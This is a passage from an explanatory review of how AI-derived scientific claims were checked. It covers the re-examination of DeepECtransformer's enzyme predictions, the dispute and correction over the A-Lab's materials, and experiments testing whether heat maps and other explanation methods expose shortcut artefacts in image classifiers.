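The labels are also mostly computer predictions. At most about 1 per cent of the 22.5 million sequences came from Swiss-Prot, the part of UniProt that curators review by hand, and most functions in UniProt were assigned by similarity to an enzyme that people have studied. The test therefore measured mainly how well the network reproduced the labels of older programs. But the network doesn't always copy their mistakes. It predicted that an algal enzyme acts on malate, while UniProt listed lactate, and an experiment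 by Kim and colleagues confirmed the network's prediction.

The researchers also tested three of the new predictions in the laboratory. Of the 295 proteins, they kept 179 that another program predicted would dissolve well, then picked one at random from each of three broad classes of enzyme. They produced each protein in *E. coli*, purified it, mixed it with the predicted substrate and measured how fast it worked.

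| Protein | Predicted enzyme | Network's score | Activity (units per mg) | Activity of a known enzyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YgfF | Glucose 1-dehydrogenase | 0.63 | 306 | 206 |
| YjdM | Phosphonoacetate hydrolase | 0.61 | 140 | 60 |
| YciO | L-threonylcarbamoyladenylate synthase | 0.91 | 0.071 | 0.006 to 0.011 |

All three had the predicted activity and outperformed an enzyme from another bacterium, but three successes are too few to estimate precisely the success rate among the other 461.

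Finally, Kim and colleagues checked the network's rule using its attention weights. A transformer uses these weights to determine how much each position in a sequence contributes to the processing of the others. The researchers averaged the weights for each amino acid and extracted the 16-amino-acid stretch around the highest value. In malate dehydrogenase, the highlighted amino acids included the active site, where the reaction takes place, and the site that binds a helper molecule. In YciO, the highlighted amino acids matched a known signature of the predicted enzyme family. The researchers concluded that the network had learned to find the functional regions of enzymes.

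### Checking the predictions one by one

Valérie de Crécy-Lagard's laboratory had studied one of the three proteins, YciO, more than a decade earlier. *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (Thomas, 2025) reports that she knew the claim about YciO was wrong, which led her and her colleagues to look at the rest.

For each protein, the reviewers compared the predicted EC number with the protein's UniProt entry and consulted databases of protein families and metabolic pathways. They also used PaperBLAST, a tool that finds publications about a protein and its relatives. They gave a prediction 2 points if the evidence agreed with it, 0 if the evidence contradicted it, and 1 if they could not tell. A prediction scored 0 if, for example, experiments had shown that another protein was solely responsible for the predicted reaction, or if *E. coli* was known not to carry out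 that reaction.

| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already listed the function | 136 |
| Less precise than existing knowledge | 27 |
| Correct and missing from UniProt | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Wrong: function belongs to a related protein | 42 |
| Wrong: other evidence contradicts it | 77 |
| Wrong: same EC number repeated for many proteins | 126 |

Thomas, whose essay describes the preprint, gives 135 predictions already in UniProt and 148 repeated ones. The journal version has 136 and 126.

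Of the 136, 121 had exactly the same EC number in UniProt, and 87 per cent of those were already in the version that supplied the training data. The network may just have been repeating labels from its training. These predictions also count as correct only because they agree with UniProt, whose own entries for such poorly studied proteins may be computer predictions.

Excluding the 136 and the 27 less precise ones leaves 290 predictions that could have been new to biologists. Three were right, 245 were wrong and 42 were uncertain, so the success rate was between 1 and 16 per cent. The lower figure is probably too low, because a correct prediction about something nobody has studied would have no literature to support it and would count as uncertain.

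The evidence against the 126 repeated predictions is less direct than the evidence against the other 119. Repetition alone is weak evidence of error, since *E. coli* has 29 annotated histidine kinases, enzymes that help it sense its surroundings. But the network predicted 12 more, none of which resembles a histidine kinase in sequence, and experiments have established other functions for eight of them. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suggest that a model without useful features predicts labels that are common in its training data. They write that most of the repeated predictions were errors, so a few may be correct, yet they gave all 126 a score of 0. Even if none of the 126 is counted as an error, published evidence contradicts 26 per cent of the 453 predictions.

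The network labelled two non-enzymes as enzymes that modify RNA. EutK is a building block of a protein shell, and PerR regulates genes. The network's labelled training examples were all enzymes, and Kim and colleagues set its thresholds on enzymes too, so neither step taught it to recognise non-enzymes. They warn that CLEAN, a rival program, assigns an EC number to any protein. Their own program can leave a protein without one, but evidently doesn't do so reliably.

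### An enzyme without its pathway

The network predicted that the *E. coli* protein YjhQ was mycothiol synthase (EC 2.3.1.189), which completes the production of mycothiol, a small sulphur-containing molecule found in certain other bacteria. *E. coli* does not make mycothiol, and its genome lacks the genes for the other enzymes in the pathway. Even if YjhQ could carry out the reaction in a test tube, it would have no substrate in the cell.

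UniProt lists YjhQ as an uncharacterised enzyme with the partial EC number 2.3.1, so the network may have identified the general type of enzyme but predicted the wrong substrate. An attention map would then highlight a real active site, and a biologist who looked only at the map would find nothing wrong. The error becomes obvious only when someone looks up the pathway and searches the *E. coli* genome for its other steps. The network receives one protein at a time, without the rest of the genome or the name of the organism.

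A computer could make this comparison for every prediction, and de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues criticise the model for having no mechanism to catch illogical predictions. An automatic filter would have to allow for the fact that a pathway can appear incomplete when biologists have not yet identified one of its genes. But in the case described here, all the other steps are missing and so is the product.

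The opposite mistake is to assign a protein a job that another protein already does. The network predicted that YrhB makes 6-carboxytetrahydropterin, a compound that *E. coli* produces with the enzyme QueD. Mutants without QueD lose this activity even though they still have the gene for YrhB. If YrhB did the same job, the mutants should have kept some of the activity, unless they had switched that gene off. Finding this error took a published experiment on QueD, which a search for papers on YrhB alone might miss.

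### YciO in a test tube and in living cells

The dispute over YciO is harder to settle because laboratory evidence supports the prediction. The network predicted that YciO has the same function as TsaC, another *E. coli* protein. TsaC makes L-threonylcarbamoyladenylate, an intermediate in the chemical modification of transfer RNA, which brings amino acids to the cell's protein-making machinery. The two proteins are paralogues, meaning that their genes arose from the duplication of a single ancestral gene. After a duplication, one copy can keep the original function while the other takes on a new one, and the two may still look much alike.

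Gerdes, El Yacoubi and colleagues (2011), in *Synergistic use of plant-prokaryote comparative genomics for functional annotations*, describe the earlier experiments in living cells, in which de Crécy-Lagard took part. The researchers put *E. coli*'s own *tsaC* gene (then called *yrdC*) under the control of a chemical switch, and the cells grew only when the gene was on. When it was off, supplying the equivalent gene from yeast, the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* or an archaeon kept the cells alive, but supplying *yciO* did not. In yeast that had lost its own version of the gene, *tsaC* restored the RNA modification and *yciO* again failed. Unlike *tsaC*, *yciO* is not essential to *E. coli*.

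A gene can fail such a test because the cell doesn't make a working protein from it. That is unlikely here, since Kim and colleagues obtained soluble YciO from *E. coli*.

Kim and colleagues found that YciO's activity was 6 to 13 times higher than that of the *B. subtilis* enzyme. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues compared YciO with *E. coli*'s own TsaC, at what they describe as the same enzyme concentration and similar conditions. TsaC made 2.8 micromoles of product per litre per minute and YciO made 0.14 nanomoles, a 20,000-fold difference. Together, the two comparisons would make TsaC more than 100,000 times as active as the *B. subtilis* enzyme, even though the *B. subtilis* enzyme can replace TsaC in living cells. The assays are therefore probably not all comparable, and the 20,000-fold figure is uncertain.

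If the difference is anywhere near that large, contamination could also explain YciO's activity. One molecule of TsaC among 20,000 of YciO would be enough, and the YciO came from *E. coli* cells, which also make TsaC. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues propose that YciO may have kept a trace of its ancestor's activity, or that it may need a partner protein or act mainly on a different substrate. If any of these explanations is right, the test-tube result does not establish YciO's role in the cell. The experiments in living cells are stronger evidence because they test that role directly.

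### Clues from neighbouring genes

De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues also looked at where the genes lie. In bacteria, genes that work together often lie side by side. Gerdes and colleagues estimate that about 35 per cent of bacterial metabolic genes are in such clusters, and consider a cluster more informative when the species that share it are more distantly related.

In a comparison of 54,820 sequences from the family, *yciO* and *tsaC* had different neighbouring genes. In many species, *yciO* lies close to a gene for an enzyme that trims ribosomal RNA, part of the protein-making machinery. YciO also has a large, positively charged surface patch that probably binds RNA. The patch is conserved in YciO proteins from many species but absent from TsaC proteins. This evidence suggests a role involving ribosomal RNA, but YciO's function is still unknown.

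De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues rated the prediction for YjdM, another of the three proteins in the laboratory test, as uncertain, despite the protein's high activity in the test tube. The network predicted that YjdM acts on a class of chemicals called phosphonates. In *E. coli*, its gene lies next to genes for breaking down phosphonates, but in most other species it has different neighbours, so the *E. coli* genome alone is not enough to confirm the prediction. Later genetic work also contradicted an early report that the protein helps to break down phosphonates, and the known enzyme for this reaction belongs to an unrelated family.

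They accepted the prediction for the third protein, YgfF, because an existing classification of its family predicts the same function. They cite no evidence from living cells for it, so they held it to a lower standard than the other two. Of the three predictions that had succeeded in the laboratory, they left one as a success, one as an open case, and the highest-scoring one as an error.

### Why the motifs looked right

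The attention maps for YciO highlighted a signature of TsaC's enzyme family, but YciO has kept most of TsaC's active site, so the two proteins largely share the highlighted region. That region is good evidence that they are related, which nobody disputes. To tell them apart, the network would have to use features that only one of them has, such as the charged patch or a short sequence pattern that Gerdes and colleagues found in TsaC and its working equivalents but not in YciO.

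Those differences appear in the sequences, so a network could learn them if the training labels separated the two groups, but the labels probably did not. Kim and colleagues report that the training sequence most similar to YciO was labelled with TsaC's EC number, and they inspected the motifs to see whether the network was relying on that similarity alone. The similar sequence may well be a mislabelled YciO from another bacterium. If such labels are common, a network that repeats the mistake is marked correct on the held-out test, because the test labels contain it too.

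De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues tried a different explanation method, called LIME. For correct predictions, a few amino acids stood out, often at known functional sites. For all three kinds of error, the profiles were nearly flat, which suggests that a flat profile could warn of an error. But each profile is an average over a whole category. If "correct" here means only the three predictions with that label in their scheme, averaging would flatten sharp peaks far less in that category than in one of 126 unrelated proteins. The averages also don't show how well the method would flag an individual error such as YciO.

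### The developers' position and other predictors

Kim and colleagues call the 464 functions "putative" and say elsewhere that the program's predictions are candidates for further review and need experimental confirmation. But they also say that the three assays demonstrate the program's ability to discover previously unknown metabolic functions. KAIST, the South Korean university where most of the team works, went further and announced that the model had been used "to discover 464 enzymes". The narrowest claim, that the three proteins showed the predicted activities in a test tube, still holds after the review. Kim and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply or a correction.

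Biologists who start from context can do considerably better, at least on proteins they choose. Gerdes and colleagues used gene neighbourhoods, pathways and their own expertise to predict functions for 41 protein families. By the time they published, experiments had confirmed 19 of the predictions and refuted 4. They chose families with informative neighbouring genes, often in areas they knew well, so the success rate would probably be lower across all unknown proteins.

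The review's error counts apply only to DeepECtransformer. For newer predictors, de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues collected published benchmark scores rather than running the programs on the 453 proteins. Precision and recall for two of these predictors, GloEC and MAPred, range from 10 to 80 per cent, depending on the test set. Scores are high for well-studied, clearly separated groups of enzymes and low when a program must distinguish similar enzymes or classify ones unlike those in its training data. CLEAN scored better than DeepECtransformer in Kim and colleagues' comparison but failed to predict the activities of YgfF and YjdM. YciO is not listed among its failures, so CLEAN apparently made the same prediction as DeepECtransformer for that protein, as expected if the error comes from the shared database.

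Any classifier that learns from existing EC numbers can't assign a function that has no number yet, and one that reads a single sequence can't check whether a pathway is missing. More accurate EC numbers would not establish a protein's role in the cell. *A Two-Stage ESM-Based Machine Learning Pipeline*, which presents a newer predictor, acknowledges that enzymes with the same EC number can differ in substrate preference and physiological role.

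## Manual re-analysis of an automated laboratory's claimed materials

In 2024, critics of the A-Lab, a robotic chemistry laboratory in Berkeley, California, reviewed its X-ray measurements and concluded that it had made no new materials. The A-Lab's developers responded with their own review of the same measurements, and in 2026 they confirmed 36 of the laboratory's 40 reported successes.

### From a calculated crystal to a powder

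The A-Lab makes inorganic compounds by heating mixtures of powders, as Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) describe in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. They took their targets from the Materials Project, a database of crystal structures with calculated energies. Each target had to be stable or nearly stable according to those calculations, meaning that no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a noticeably lower energy. It also had to be missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a large catalogue of experimentally known crystals. The researchers then removed every composition that appeared in a standard handbook or in a collection of recipes from more than 24,000 papers, which left 432 candidates. They expected 146 of these to be stable in air, and chose 58 whose ingredients were easy to get.

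For each target, a learned model proposed up to five sets of ingredients based on how chemists had made similar compounds, and another model predicted the heating temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes. If the target made up half of the product or less, a third program proposed a new recipe.

To do this, the program had to know what had formed instead. Early attempts at CaFe<sub>2</sub>P<sub>2</sub>O<sub>9</sub>, for example, stopped at two simpler phosphates, which would release only 8 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom by reacting further. The program found a route through a different intermediate that would release 77 thousandths, and 75 per cent of the new product was the target. Misidentifying a product could therefore misdirect later experiments as well as distort the final count.

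### What X-rays can distinguish

A crystal is a repeating arrangement of atoms, and X-rays reflect from its parallel layers. Reflections from successive layers reinforce one another only at certain angles. For layers a distance *d* apart and X-rays of wavelength *λ*, the first of these angles satisfies Bragg's law,

*λ* = 2*d* sin *θ*,

and the instrument records a peak at 2*θ*. A powder contains countless tiny crystals pointing in all directions, so all the sets of layers produce their peaks at once, on a single curve of intensity against angle. The positions of the peaks depend on the distances between layers, and their heights depend on which atoms the layers contain. Chemists call each crystalline substance in a sample a phase. The pattern of a mixture is the sum of the patterns of its phases, so a few known phases together can produce peaks close to those expected from one new compound.

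A disordered crystal can also resemble an ordered one. In the target Mg<sub>3</sub>NiO<sub>4</sub>, magnesium and nickel share the metal positions in a structure like that of table salt. In the predicted crystal, which is ordered, layers in which half the metal atoms are nickel alternate with layers in which all are magnesium, and this sequence repeats every 4.20 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). For X-rays with a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, Bragg's law gives a peak at 21.1 degrees for this spacing.

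But the metals can also occupy these positions at random, with three magnesium atoms for each nickel atom. All the layers then have the same average composition, so the sequence repeats every 2.10 ångströms and the first peak from these layers is at 43.0 degrees. The ordered crystal also has a peak there, and only a few extra peaks, such as the one at 21.1 degrees, show that its metals are ordered.

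The height of that extra peak is proportional to

(*f*<sub>Ni</sub> − *f*<sub>Mg</sub>)²,

where *f* measures how strongly an atom scatters X-rays and is roughly its number of electrons. Nickel has 28 electrons and magnesium 12, so the peak should be easy to see. Tin and antimony have 50 and 51. In the same arrangement, their extra peak would be about 250 times weaker, and an ordinary measurement could not reveal whether they were ordered.

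Random mixing of this kind is called compositional disorder and is very common in inorganic crystals. However, the Materials Project contains only ordered structures, so a predicted crystal that contains several similar metals will always be ordered, whether or not the real one is. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London and one of the critics, told Chemistry World that ordered structures are much easier to calculate.

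### How the A-Lab identified its products

A neural network first identified the phases in each sample. Szymanski and colleagues trained a separate copy for each target, using ICSD crystals made of the same elements and the target's calculated structure. They simulated 200 patterns for each crystal, varied to imitate strain, impurities and other imperfections. To analyse a sample, they ran the network 100 times, each time with a random half of its connections switched off, and took the phase it identified most often. The network could identify only phases in its training set, which always included the target.

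A second program then checked these phases by Rietveld refinement. This method calculates the pattern that a proposed set of phases would produce, and adjusts their amounts, dimensions and other properties to match the measurement. A common measure of the remaining mismatch is

*R*<sub>wp</sub> = √[ Σ *w*(observed − calculated)² / Σ *w*(observed)² ],

where the sums run over all measured angles and *w* gives more weight to the more precise points.

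Szymanski and colleagues explain in the paper's supplementary information that they trained the refinement program by rewarding it for lowering *R*<sub>wp</sub> in few steps. They trained it on eight patterns from samples of a single compound and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. The program could change a crystal's dimensions by up to 10 per cent, enough to shift a peak at 43 degrees by four or five degrees. When it produced a poor fit, people took over. If they suspected disorder, they tried a disordered version of the target.

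A low *R*<sub>wp</sub> is not enough to identify a compound. Slightly wrong peak shapes can raise *R*<sub>wp</sub> as much as a peak that is absent from the model, but only the unexplained peak suggests that the sample contains something else. In Mg<sub>3</sub>NiO<sub>4</sub>, a few small peaks show whether the magnesium and nickel atoms are ordered, but these peaks barely affect *R*<sub>wp</sub>.

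### The claim and the critique

In November 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported that the laboratory had made 41 of its 58 targets in 17 days. In seven of the 41, the target made up less than half of the product. Two more targets formed after people reground one sample and repeated another synthesis at a higher temperature, bringing the total to 43.

Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton University, raised doubts soon after publication. They and their co-workers then re-examined all 43 compounds in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The table lists the problems they found in the 36 samples that were supposed to contain mostly the target compound. Some samples had more than one problem.

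| Problem | Samples |
|---|---|
| Fit too poor to support a conclusion | 18 |
| Fit used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence of the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| Compound already reported | 3 |

Leeman and colleagues accepted that the laboratory had made three of the 58 targets as predicted, though they considered the fits for two of them poor. They concluded that none of the 43 materials was new, because other researchers had already reported these three. The most convincing of the three was CaFe<sub>2</sub>P<sub>2</sub>O<sub>9</sub>. Mineralogists described it as a natural mineral in 2023, after Szymanski and colleagues submitted their paper but before it was published.

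Leeman and colleagues reconstructed the measurements from published plots, so their data are less precise than the originals, and they do not claim that their own fits are definitive. Their main argument is that anyone who claims a new material has to show that it explains the measured pattern better than known materials do, and that a good fit to the new material alone does not show this.

### Three compounds in detail

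For Mg<sub>3</sub>NiO<sub>4</sub>, the measured pattern has no peak at 21.1 degrees, so the predicted order is absent. The crystal's dimensions indicate its composition, because they change almost linearly as nickel replaces magnesium. The repeat distance is 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. The structure file that Szymanski and colleagues published gives 4.203, so the share of nickel is

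(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26,

very close to the intended quarter. The sample is therefore a disordered mixed oxide with the right composition. In their supplementary information, Szymanski and colleagues cite a 1992 paper that had already reported it.

The two groups hardly disagree about what this sample contains. Szymanski and colleagues call it a pure sample of the target, because they accept a disordered version with the same composition and basic structure. Leeman and colleagues see a known oxide and no sign of the predicted crystal. (People had to regrind this sample, so it isn't one of the 36 successes in the correction.)

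In the second case, Ba<sub>2</sub>ZrSnO<sub>6</sub>, the published fit left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with four known phases. Two were unreacted ingredients, and the third was a barium–tin oxide that made up 44 per cent of the sample. The fourth was a disordered crystal with equal amounts of zirconium and tin. It has the same composition as the target, so even the critics' fit contains a disordered version of what the laboratory was trying to make, but it made up only 21 per cent of the sample.

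Diffraction could not show whether the third material, Sn<sub>2</sub>Sb<sub>2</sub>Pb<sub>4</sub>O<sub>13</sub>, was ordered or disordered, because the two forms have almost identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues fitted the measurement with the known disordered form and some tin oxide, and preferred this explanation because it requires no new material.

### The first response and the correction

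Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's two leaders, soon responded to the critics. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he offered new evidence that the compounds contained the right ingredients, but conceded that a person could refine the patterns better. He said the paper was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. Leeman and colleagues also reject his group's claim that the system can quickly prove that a substance can be made, before chemists improve the synthesis. In their view, the measurements for at least 40 of the 43 materials could equally mean that the synthesis had failed.

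*Nature* published a correction on 19 January 2026, almost 26 months after the original paper and more than 22 months after the critique. In *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026), the developers report that they re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand and that reviewers assessed this work. They first removed Zn<sub>2</sub>Cr<sub>3</sub>FeO<sub>8</sub> from the targets because they had mistakenly included it in the training data, which left 57 targets and 40 reported successes. They confirmed 36 of these successes and found the other four inconclusive, which lowers the success rate from 71 to 63 per cent.

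For each sample, they looked for known phases other than the target that could explain the same peaks, and compared the fits. In the 36 confirmed cases, they could get a satisfactory fit only by including the target. The critics had asked for this comparison, but here a disordered version of the target still counted as the target. The target also did not have to be pure, and many of the samples contain prominent by-products.

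The correction also changes the claim of novelty. Szymanski and colleagues now say they meant that the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They replaced "novel materials" in the paper's title with "inorganic materials". A one-line summary of the corrected paper on PubMed Central still credits the laboratory with 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

### Why the two reviews reached different totals

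| | Leeman and colleagues | Szymanski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Materials reviewed | 43, including two that needed human help | 40 made by the laboratory alone |
| Data | Reconstructed from plots | Original measurements |
| Main question | Did the laboratory make a new material? | Does the sample contain the target? |
| Disordered version of the target | Does not confirm the prediction | Counts as the target |
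| Result | 3 made as predicted, none new | 36 present, 4 inconclusive |

A sample can contain its target and still contain nothing new, so both totals could in principle be right. (The 36 samples in the critics' list of problems are a different set from the 36 in the correction.)

But the different questions explain only part of the gap. Of the 36 samples on the critics' list, 16 lack evidence of order but have fits that the critics did not call very poor. For many of these, the dispute is mainly about whether a disordered version should count. Another 18 have fits that the critics did call very poor, and the two groups may disagree about what those samples contain. The manual refinements, which were done after the critics wrote their review, may have resolved some of these cases.

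Even some of the 16 involve a disagreement about composition. One target, K<sub>2</sub>TiCr(PO<sub>4</sub>)<sub>3</sub>, should contain titanium and chromium. Leeman and colleagues fitted its pattern with a known phosphate that contains only titanium, plus separate chromium oxide. Titanium and chromium have similar numbers of electrons (22 and 24), so it is hard to tell from diffraction how much chromium has entered the phosphate. Measuring the elements in the whole sample wouldn't help, because the chromium is present in either case. Chemists would need to measure individual grains under an electron microscope, or make a purer sample.

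### Compositions that chemists already knew

Szymanski and colleagues argue that their success rate shows calculations can identify compounds that chemists will be able to make. The rate is less impressive if chemists had already made most of these compounds in some form. The supplementary information lists earlier reports of the same or related compositions, so readers can compare the targets that had such reports with those that did not.

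| | Earlier report | No earlier report found |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed, inconclusive or made with human help | 38 | 4 |
| Failed | 6 | 9 |

The laboratory and its staff made at most 38 of the 44 targets that had an earlier report (86 per cent) and at most 4 of the 13 that had none (31 per cent). The comparison is rough because some of the reported compositions match the targets only loosely. The researchers may also have searched harder for earlier reports when critics had questioned whether a compound was new.

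The four targets without an earlier report are the best remaining candidates for new materials, but Leeman and colleagues dispute all four. They considered the fits for three too poor to count as evidence. The fourth, CaNi(PO<sub>3</sub>)<sub>4</sub>, has almost the same predicted pattern as a known compound that contains nickel but no calcium.

The 63 per cent therefore comes mostly from compositions that chemists had made before. It is still some evidence about the recipes, because Szymanski and colleagues kept the earlier reports out of the recipe programs' data, so the programs could not simply copy them.

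Researchers disagree about whether a disordered product confirms a prediction. Szymanski and colleagues argue that computational screening commonly uses an ordered structure to represent a compound that may be partly disordered. Leeman and colleagues reply that order affects a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. The disordered product is good enough for someone who only wants to know whether the elements will combine in one crystal, but not for someone who chose the target for a property calculated from the ordered structure, because the sample may not have that property.

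The correction reports no change to how the laboratory identifies its products. The manual refinements checked past results but did not inform the A-Lab's decisions. Szymanski and colleagues write that future laboratories would benefit from algorithms that handle impurities better, and from other instruments such as electron microscopes and mass spectrometers. Until identification is reliable, people will have to check the samples, and Leeman and colleagues warn that a robotic laboratory that has to wait for these checks may be no faster than an ordinary one.

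## Whether explanations help reviewers find artefacts they were not told about

The A-Lab's critics knew which X-ray peaks an ordered crystal should produce and could see that they were missing. A reviewer of a learned model often has no such clear sign to look for, because the model may rely on an artefact in the data that nobody has noticed. Explanation methods estimate what influenced a model's answer, so they might lead a reviewer to it. But in controlled experiments, they have mostly confirmed visible artefacts that the experimenters already knew about.

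### Three kinds of explanation

A heat map colours each part of an input by its estimated influence on the model's answer. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Other kinds divide the score itself among the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, splits the score among the values in the network's last layer, then splits each share among the values in the layer before, and so on back to the image.

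A concept test measures whether a model responds to a property that a person has named. To test for stripes, researchers collect images with and without stripes and record the values that each produces in one of the network's inner layers. They fit a linear classifier to separate the two groups, which gives a direction in which the values become more "striped". Then they calculate how much the score for a class rises when the values move in that direction. Physicists who match a jet tagger's decisions with known observables are similarly limited to finding the quantities on their list.

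The third kind of explanation ranks training examples by influence. It estimates how much the error on one answer would change if a given training example had slightly more weight in training. If a model labels a hand X-ray "pre-puberty" and the most influential training images all carry the same hospital's tag, reviewers may suspect that the model relies on the tag.

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, point out that concept tests can measure only effects that someone has already thought of. Heat maps don't require anyone to name a possible artefact first, but someone has to look through thousands of them, and what that person finds depends on their perception and knowledge of the subject.

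### A heat map for three inputs

Suppose a model scores photographs for horses using three inputs: how clearly a horse's outline appears (*x*₁), how much fence is visible (*x*₂), and whether a printed tag appears in the corner (*x*₃). Its rule is

score = *x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ + 4*x*₃,

and it answers "horse" when the score is above 0.9. In a linear model, each input's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value. The table gives the contributions for two photographs that differ only in the tag.

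| Photograph | Outline (*x*₁ = 0.8) | Fence (*x*₂ = 0.4) | Tag | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With tag (*x*₃ = 1) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Without tag (*x*₃ = 0) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |

The model correctly labels both photographs "horse". In the first, the tag contributes 80 per cent of the score, so a heat map would highlight the corner containing the tag. In the second, the outline contributes 80 per cent, so the model appears to recognise horses properly. A reviewer who happens to see only photographs without tags would not learn about the shortcut.

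A gradient map of this model would show the weights 1, 0.5 and 4 for both photographs, so it would reveal the tag's importance even in a photograph without a tag. This works only because the model is linear. In a neural network, the effect of brightening one pixel depends on the others. Brightening a single pixel in an empty corner does not create a tag, so the map may not reveal the tag's importance there.

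### The horse classifier and the source tag

Heat maps became popular partly because of discoveries like the one in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Both did very well on held-out images. For horses, the neural network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the heat maps for the other classifier, an older type called a Fisher vector classifier, mostly highlighted the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag there naming the photograph's source, and nobody had noticed that such tags appeared mainly on horse pictures.

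When the researchers then cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's score barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

Looking at heat maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also had a computer group them by similar patterns. It sorted the heat maps for horses into four groups. One highlighted horses and riders, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and the other two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures.

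The grouping also exposed a fault in the neural network, which had seemed the better model. The network needs square images, so the software pads the edges of any that aren't square. For pictures of aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

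Grouping heat maps means people have fewer to look at, but someone still has to decide which patterns are shortcuts. That was easy when the pattern was a printed tag, but it would be much harder for Haskell-Luevano's large ring molecules.

### Artefacts planted on purpose

Lapuschkin and colleagues could not know how many other artefacts their heat maps had failed to reveal. To measure this, researchers need models whose faults they already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made such models by planting artefacts in training images. The networks had to sort X-rays of hands into five age groups (12,282 images), grade X-rays of knees for arthritis (5,778 images), and identify ten breeds of dog from photographs.

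For each faulty model, the researchers added one artefact (a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class, such as "pre-puberty". To check whether the model had come to rely on the artefact, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many answers switched to the artefact's class. They treated a model as relying on the artefact if more than 85 per cent switched, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent did for every artefact and class.

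They tested four types of heat map and compared the maps using a measure of visual similarity. Values of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity, and above 0.75 high similarity. The table shows the range across the four types for the hand X-rays.

| Heat maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on images with the artefact, and an ideal map marking only the artefact | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
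| Faulty and normal models on images without the artefact | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Faulty and normal models on images with the artefact | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

In the first row, the simulated reviewer knows about the artefact and chooses images that contain it. The heat maps highlight the tag fairly well but largely miss the blur, which is spread over the whole background and is hard to see anyway.

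In the second row, the reviewer has only ordinary images, and high similarity means that nothing in the maps would raise suspicion. Most of the values are low, so the two models' maps differ. But networks trained from different random starting weights may also produce different maps, and a real reviewer has no normal copy of the model to compare it with. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert someone who didn't know about the artefact.

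The third row concerns false alarms, where the maps highlighted a tag even though the model ignored tags. This happened often. For the dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal models matched the ideal map slightly better (0.76) than those of models that relied on the tag (0.71). A bright spot on a tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. Adding or removing the tag and checking whether the model's answer changes, as in the Ferrari test, gives much better evidence.

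Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, scored highest for finding the known tag (0.81), but its maps were also the most alike for faulty and normal models. A likely reason is that its maps depend more on the image than on what the network has learned. In the earlier study *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and found that guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed when the upper layers became random.

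Concept tests gave fewer false alarms. When the researchers tested for each artefact by name, the tests detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts that a radiologist would use, such as the wrist and particular finger joints, the results looked much the same for faulty and normal models. A reviewer who tested only those concepts would therefore have missed even the tag.

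The ranking of training examples responded to all three artefacts, including the blur. When a test image contained the artefact, more of the most influential training images contained it too. A reviewer would still have to choose such a test image and notice what the training images had in common. The share of influential examples from the correct class, a common measure of whether a ranking looks sensible, rose for the faulty models because all the images with the artefact belonged to one class. A reviewer who saw mostly pre-puberty hands at the top of the ranking might conclude that the model had learned well.

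### How people use the explanations

The 2020 study also tested whether people act on what a heat map shows. The researchers put all the birds in a training set in front of sky and all the dogs in front of bamboo. When shown backgrounds without animals, the resulting network labelled sky as "bird" and bamboo as "dog" 97 per cent of the time, and the heat maps clearly highlighted the backgrounds.

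Then 54 people acted as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with a model's answers and heat maps, and said, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend selling the model. The table gives the median ratings for three types of heat map.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
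|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on partly wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

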